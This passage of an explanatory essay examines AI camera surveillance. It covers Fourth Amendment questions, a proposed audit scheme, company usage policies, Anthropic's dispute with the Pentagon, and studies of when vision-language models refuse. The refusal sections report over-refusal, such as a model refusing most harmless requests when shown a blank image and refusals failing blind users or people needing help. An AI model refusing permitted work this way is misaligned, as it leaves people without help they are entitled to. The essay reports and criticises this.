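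The first step is weaker than the second. Ferguson describes the software as searching a set of stored, labelled images for a match, but a trained network doesn't consult its training images when it processes a new frame. Even if it did, that alone wouldn't make the process a search under the Fourth Amendment, where the word has a special meaning. For example, an officer who scans a crowd for a red hat isn't conducting a Fourth Amendment search.

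The second step doesn't depend on how the software recognizes a hat. Human officers could not watch 32,000 cameras and remember everyone on them, much as they could not track every phone before phone companies kept records. General models strengthen this argument because police can use them to search for almost anything they can describe.

Defenders of the software can reply that every camera films what passers-by can already see, and that if police may lawfully watch the footage, watching it faster reveals nothing private. *Tuggle* supports them, since the court there held that 18 months of lawful watching was not a search. *Carpenter* is the best answer, because the Court there refused to treat a vast, cheap record of someone's movements as equivalent to an officer following them. But that case dealt with phones, which people carry indoors, so a court could accept Ferguson's concern and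 still rule for the police.

Ferguson's argument is also stronger for some uses than for others. He distinguishes live viewing, searches of past footage, and alerts for unusual activity. Searching a citywide archive resembles the tracking in *Carpenter* and Baltimore. A loitering alert does not track anyone across the city, so it could easily fall outside the Fourth Amendment even if courts accept his argument about archives.

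The amendment would still limit what officers do after an alert, because detaining someone is a seizure and requires reasonable suspicion of a crime. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police couldn't detain a man just because he looked suspicious in an area known for drugs. A loitering alert alone would probably not be enough. But officers may approach anyone and ask questions as long as the person is free to leave, although many people won't feel that they are.

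Courts are also a slow and partial remedy. A defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence, but that doesn't help someone whom police question and release. If officers relied in good faith on an invalid warrant, courts often admit what they found. Ferguson would prefer legislators to set rules before police use the software.

### Random audits of AI cameras

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed a way to enforce such rules. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes his design for streets with enough cameras to follow people and vehicles continuously. Each city would run its own AI behind a firewall, and an independent body called the Recorder would control what leaves the system.

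Before releasing any output, the operator would declare what the output is for and which cameras and hours it covers. The Recorder would check the declaration against the legal rules and write its decision to a record that is hard to alter. It couldn't see the footage or the output, so it wouldn't become another group of people watching the street.

That also means the Recorder can't verify that a declaration is true. An operator could claim to need footage to find a missing child and then use it for something else. Fujii therefore adds unannounced audits, in which inspectors compare the declaration with what the operator released. Operators who lied could face administrative penalties, criminal charges and public exposure.

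Fujii sets no minimum audit rate, but says that misuse should cost more than it is worth:

$$p \times S > B$$

Here *p* is the chance of getting caught and punished, *S* the severity of the punishment and *B* the benefit of the misuse. If inspectors audit one release in 100 and always detect a lie, *S* must be more than 100 times *B* to deter the operator. Losing a job or going to prison might deter an individual officer, but a fine might not deter a city, which would pay it with taxpayers' money.

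Random audits are better at catching repeated misuse. At that rate, the Florida officer who looked up an ex-girlfriend's plate 69 times would have had about a 50% chance of facing at least one audit, compared with 1% for someone who looked once. Both figures assume that inspectors can recognize the lie, which may be hard. If an officer requests the right streets and hours to find a missing child but then watches the footage for an ex-partner, the footage released would match the declaration.

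The design has other gaps. An operator who bypasses the firewall leaves no record, and the Recorder could come under the influence of the operators it oversees. Fujii suggests that the Recorder be a court, or a body between the courts and the administration, supervised by several parties. The Recorder also wouldn't judge the rules themselves, so if a city allowed alerts for homeless people who sit down, the Recorder would approve them.

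Whether residents would accept such streets is uncertain. Fujii counts people as accepting the cameras only if they say they do, and say so because they have benefited or suffered no harm. They also must not have changed their routes, what they look up, what they say or which gatherings they attend. Under this definition, saying yes only because the cameras are unavoidable counts as giving up.

His own evidence doesn't meet that standard. In an earlier experiment, he put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents responded positively, but he didn't measure whether anyone behaved differently. Those cameras were also much less intrusive than AI that follows everyone on a street.

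Fujii expects little avoidance if operators control the information properly, and wants to test this with anonymous surveys. But people may not notice that they have started taking another street, or may not want to admit why. A better test would be to count pedestrians and people at public meetings before and after cameras are installed, especially if the results were compared with those from similar streets without cameras.

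## What model refusals and terms of use can prevent

Courts and regulators can restrict the people who run a camera system, and the company that makes the model can add its own limits. It can train the model to refuse some requests, set terms of use, close the accounts of customers who break them, and negotiate separate contracts with governments. Users notice refusals most, but the model has very little information on which to base them.

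### Three requests about one clip

Suppose a camera films a man who stands outside a station for ten minutes and talks to two people. A user could send the clip to a general video model with any of these requests:

| Request | A helpful use | A harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe what each person is doing." | Telling a blind traveler what is happening ahead | Building a searchable record of everyone who passes |
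| "Flag anyone loitering." | Finding a passenger who may be considering suicide | Moving homeless people on |
| "Name this man and list whom he met." | Tracing a kidnapping suspect | Tracing an ex-partner or a protest organizer |

Only the request for a name shows the user's goal, which is to identify one person and find his contacts. A model can refuse that request based on its wording alone, but the wording doesn't show whether the user is a detective with a warrant or a stalker. The requests to describe people and flag loiterers read the same whether the use is helpful or harmful.

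The clip and the question also contain no information about the scale of the monitoring. An operator who checks one clip every ten seconds sends 8,640 requests a day for each camera, or about 8.6 million for 1,000 cameras. Each request contains a few frames and a question, just like one from a homeowner who checks a doorbell camera once. A year of descriptions from 1,000 cameras could add up to a record of someone's day, even though no single description is one.

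The model also cannot determine who will act on its answer. The answer "A person is standing near the entrance" could lead a station employee to offer help or a guard to make the person leave. At Kenwood High, the harm came from a principal's phone call after reviewers had cancelled the alert, and no model could have predicted the call from the picture. Operators can state their purpose in the instructions they give a model, but the model cannot verify it.

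### How often models refuse to link people to their data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, tested over 50 models on tasks close to the request for the man's name and contacts. They invented 40 people and gave each one ten pictures and a written record. The linking tasks included deciding whether two pictures showed the same person and working from a face to a location and then to an identity. They counted refusals as failures, so the scores measure how much someone misusing the model would get from it.

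Their summary says that 60% of widely used models could link details to an individual with "up to 80% accuracy". The detailed results are more worrying, since 11 of the 18 models listed for these tasks scored above 80%. The researchers also separated what five of the models could do from what they were willing to do:

| Model | Refused | Correct, counting refusals as failures | Correct when it answered |
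|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 84% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored low mainly because they refused. Their accuracy on the questions they answered suggests that they could have done much of what they declined to do, though those questions may have been easier. Refusal was therefore the main protection these models offered, but GPT-5 refused in fewer than half of its responses.

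Refusal rates also varied with the language and content of the question. GPT-5 refused 56% of the linking questions in Chinese and 43% in English, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 28% of questions in Chinese and 8% in English. Across models, the average refusal rate was 11% for simple one-step inferences but only 4% for connecting a picture with a written record, which is closer to what an investigator would want. Models refused questions about biological and social traits more often than questions about details that identify a particular person.

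GPT-5's refusal rate also ranged from 30% to 68%, depending on a setting that controls how much the model reasons. A customer who changed that setting to save money could change the refusal rate without meaning to.

These results come from neat sets of still images and documents about invented people. They are decent evidence of which requests models will refuse, but weaker evidence of how well models could follow a real person through hours of street video. All the models in the table now have successors.

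### How the picture affects refusals

Whether a model refuses a question can also depend on the ethnicity of the person in the picture. In *VISTA* (2026), Liao, Deng and Ren asked six models the same questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% about Middle Eastern people.

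The test used only ten AI-generated pictures per group, so a few unusual ones could have affected the rates. But the gaps remained with ten real photographs per group. Both models with high refusal rates are small and fairly old, and the study doesn't show that current large models behave this way.

Qwen2-VL refused requests about pictures of Black people less often, which gave them less protection if refusals prevent unwanted analysis. The model was also less helpful to users who needed descriptions of pictures of Asian people, because it refused those requests more often.

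Adding a blank image to a request can change how readily a model refuses it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, sent 17 open-weight models 1,319 harmless requests and 655 harmful ones, with and without a plain white image. Because some models have a reasoning mode that can be on or off, there were 22 settings in all. The blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven.

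The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study vigilance. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

$$\text{separation} = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{threshold} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Separation measures how well the refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower threshold means that the model refuses more of everything.

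With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 90.1% to 96.8%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. The model became more cautious, with its threshold falling from about −0.5 to −1.2, and somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, with its separation falling from about 1.5 to 1.2.

None of the requests concerned surveillance, but the finding is relevant because every question about footage includes images. A company that tests refusals only with text could badly misjudge how its model will behave when connected to a camera.

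The separation formula also shows why refusal works so poorly for loitering. If helpful and harmful users send the same frames and words, *H* equals *F* and the separation is zero. However often the company makes the model refuse, the model will turn away the same share of both groups. Better training can't fix this unless the model also gets reliable information about the user.

### What the companies' rules say

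Terms of use can cover what a single request doesn't reveal, such as who the customer is and what the system is for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the company's Claude models, and the current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter.

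| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Bans tracking a person's location, movements or associations without consent | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorization | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
| Biometric identification | Bans face recognition for tracking people | Bans live remote identification in public and face databases without consent | Bans using biometrics without legally required consent |
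| Emotion inference | Bans it except for medical or safety reasons | Bans it at work and in schools, with the same exceptions | Has no specific rule |
| Police use | Bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest or charge someone | Requires OpenAI's approval | Has no specific rule |
| Exceptions | Can agree different limits with some government customers | Can approve particular partners and uses | Can allow uses whose public benefits substantially outweigh the harms |

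Anthropic's rules are strictest for police. An officer can use a loitering alert to choose whom to check, so the alert comes close to suggesting a decision to investigate. It is less clear how the rules apply to a shop that runs the same software. The policy allows aggregated or anonymized analysis, so the shop could probably count how many people linger by the door, but sending a guard after one of them looks more like tracking a person without consent.

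Several of OpenAI's bans closely follow the EU's AI Act, including those on live biometric identification, emotion inference at work and crime prediction based solely on profiling. OpenAI's bans also apply outside Europe, so an employer in Texas is not allowed to use its models to judge whether workers look bored, even if no American law forbids it. OpenAI also bans classifying people by their "social behavior", which might cover identifying people as loitering.

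If read literally, Google's ban on monitoring people without consent would rule out nearly all street surveillance. It would also seem to rule out a Nest camera that uses Gemini to describe a courier who never agreed to be monitored. Google presumably reads its rule more narrowly, but it doesn't explain how in the policy.

OpenAI also has separate principles for governments, which it says apply to its current and future work with police and national security agencies. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" by a government of people within its jurisdiction. This leaves a large gap, because a city council could authorize behavior detection on 10,000 cameras and set a few rules for it. The monitoring would then be neither unauthorized nor unconstrained, although most people would probably call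 it mass surveillance.

### Monitoring accounts

Companies have to find violations before they can act on them. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn customers, limit their access or close their accounts. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

A model's maker can monitor accounts for patterns that the model can't detect from one request. For example, 1,000 cameras sending one frame a second produce 86.4 million frames a day, which would be hard to overlook. The company can also notice when a customer keeps asking about the same person. But a security firm may send video from thousands of shops through one account, so the company might not know which shop was misusing the service.

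The surveillance cases in OpenAI's threat reports mostly involve text. In February 2025, the company reported banning accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests in Western countries. In October 2025, it reported banning an account that had asked for help planning a system to compare the travel of Uyghurs and others with police records. Neither case involved using OpenAI's models to analyze camera footage.

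In both cases, the users described what they wanted to build, and investigators could find those descriptions. They would learn much less from a stream of street video with the question "Is anyone standing still?" The published bans show that OpenAI acts on some violations, but not what share it catches.

Closing an account also doesn't undo the help a user has already received. OpenAI's investigators believed that the social media tool ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so the ban couldn't switch it off.

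### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A large government customer can push back against a supplier's limits. In 2025, American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance, Gizmodo reported. Anthropic did make some exceptions for governments, letting selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns.

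The dispute in early 2026 was with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

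The department argued that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. OpenAI, which was also negotiating with the department, wrote that officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, Anthropic's ban would have restricted the department little in practice, but officials could still object to a private company deciding which lawful military uses to allow.

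Amodei argued that the law was too weak a limit because it hadn't caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. The argument is particularly strong for camera footage because American courts have mostly let police record what people do in public. "Any lawful use" could therefore include a great deal of behavioral surveillance.

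The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, according to a judge's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

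### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the contract without running into the same problem. OpenAI avoided it partly by accepting the department's main demand. The contract published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes" and then lists limits, most of which refer to existing law.

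The original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". That would have done little about street cameras, because the government could argue that what people do on a public road isn't private information.

EFF reports that after protests from users and employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the first version of the contract was "opportunistic and sloppy". Under an amendment announced on March 2, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The amendment also prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including with purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the system. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the contract excludes intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally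 governs covert intelligence gathering.

The amendment is much better than the original, because deliberate monitoring can include watching people in public. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow a system that watches everyone near a military base and incidentally records Americans. EFF also criticized the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which makes the promise depend on the government's own view of what the law allows.

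OpenAI says its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. The department can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the work. OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stood at signing, so later changes to those laws wouldn't loosen the contract's limits.

Technical control strengthens a contract, because a supplier can't act on violations it never learns of. But outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's filters and staff work on classified systems. OpenAI's main remedy for a violation is to end the contract, and the department had just shown what it might do to a company that refused its terms.

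### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label while it considered the case. The wider ban on government use remained blocked, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

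According to MeriTalk, the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. That comparison leaves out the people the department might watch. Anthropic's limit was meant to protect them, but they weren't parties to the case.

The California court later examined the government's reasons in full and called the record behind them "slim". The Pentagon insisted its supply-chain-risk designation still stood despite the ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

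On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was considering its options. The ruling allowed the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it.

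The D.C. Circuit decided whether the department could exclude a supplier. It did not rule on whether the department could use AI to watch Americans. Anthropic's refusal prevented the department from using Claude under terms that would have allowed such surveillance, and it led another company to negotiate limits in public. But the refusal couldn't restrict the department's use of other models, and the penalty gives smaller companies a strong reason to accept whatever terms the government offers.

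### What open-weight models take out of a company's control

When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's maker has no account to close and receives no record of the questions. The maker can't limit the number of cameras or correct the refusals in copies already downloaded. A license may still prohibit surveillance, but the maker would have to learn about a violation from a journalist, a whistleblower or a court case.

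Some of these models, such as Qwen3-VL, rarely refuse, and the smaller ones can run on a single workstation. Chinese suppliers such as Hikvision have their own models, so American companies' refusals don't restrict them.

The best closed models still interpret camera footage more accurately than small open-weight ones, so an operator who loses access to the closed models may end up with a less accurate system, at least at first. That wouldn't necessarily reduce harm, because the system could miss more emergencies and send guards after more innocent people.

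That advantage may not last, because extra training on thousands of labelled clips can eliminate it. A national police force could collect that many clips, though a shop might not bother.

If one company refuses to help with surveillance, an operator can often use another model, so a refusal is more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, is right that operators no longer have to wait for the technology. But the claim that pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone" goes too far for behavior detection, where false alerts still limit what operators can do.

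Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run a fall detector without sending pictures of patients to an outside company. Independent researchers can test exactly the model that a police force uses, because nobody can change their copy. The blank-image study, for example, used only open-weight models and measured changes inside some of them, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

### What refusals cost

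Blind people lose a lot when models refuse to describe others. A model could tell a blind user that a friend is across the room or that a colleague looks upset, but it would have to recognize a face or infer an emotion, often without the other person's consent. When OpenAI introduced image analysis, it held back face recognition partly because some places require consent to use biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*.

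A better rule would distinguish the blind user from a camera network. The user could store pictures of friends who consent, and the model would recognize only them. Anthropic's policy already allows analysis that people have consented to. The model wouldn't identify a stranger at the door, but a description of the stranger's clothes and behavior would often be enough.

General caution also hurts blind users more than others, because so many of their requests include a picture. Qwen3-VL-2B refused nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests in the blank-image test. Those requests were designed to sound risky, so the rate for everyday questions should be much lower, but a model that refuses more often when a request includes a picture still serves blind users poorly.

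Searches for missing people are harder to separate from harmful tracking. "Find a girl in a yellow coat" could come from police looking for a lost child or from a violent parent who has lost custody. Suppose a model receives 1,000 such requests, ten of them harmful, and refuses 45% regardless of who is asking. It would stop four or five of the harmful searches and about 446 of the other 990.

Anthropic bans tracking a person without consent and lists no exception for missing people, who can't consent, so a police force looking for one would need a special contract with Anthropic. OpenAI could approve the force in advance, and Google could decide that the public benefit outweighs the harm.

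Having the company approve a missing-persons unit seems better than leaving the decision to the model. The company can check who the officers are, require a case number and limit each search to certain streets and hours. An officer could still misuse the access, as some have with Flock, so someone would have to audit the searches. Approval also takes time, so the company would need to arrange it before a child goes missing.

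A refusal can also go unnoticed in live monitoring. If software forwards only "yes" answers, a refusal to say whether someone has collapsed looks the same to staff as a "no". If the model refuses more often when the person is Asian, as two models did in the VISTA test, Asian passengers could wait longer for help. Operators should count refusals and send urgent ones to a person.

### Which safeguard can stop which use

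The table assumes a closed model, except in the last row.

| Use | Refusal | Account monitoring | Contract or terms of use | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a stranger and listing his contacts | Can stop many requests, but unevenly | Can reveal repeated searches for one person | Can ban it, though governments may negotiate exceptions | The EU limits live face identification by police; US police may need a warrant to trace past movements |
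| Flagging people who loiter | Stops little, because helpful and harmful requests look alike | Can reveal the number of cameras, but not what guards do after an alert | Can exclude police or require approval | EU police need a legal basis; US law mainly limits what officers do after the alert |
| Searching stored footage for someone's clothes | Stops little unless the request reveals a harmful aim | Can reveal repeated searches, if the wording is similar | Can require case numbers, audits and short storage | US courts haven't settled when police need a warrant |
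| Sorting passers-by by race | Can stop openly worded requests | Can flag such requests for investigation | Can ban it and end a customer's access | The EU bans sorting people by race from biometric data |
| Judging workers' emotions | Can stop openly worded requests | Can reveal routine use by an employer | Can ban it, with medical and safety exceptions | The EU bans it at work, with the same exceptions |
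| Any of these with an open-weight model | Depends on the downloaded copy | Stops nothing, because the maker sees no requests | The maker can rarely enforce its license, but a camera supplier can set terms for its customers | Applies as it does to closed models, if someone discovers the use |
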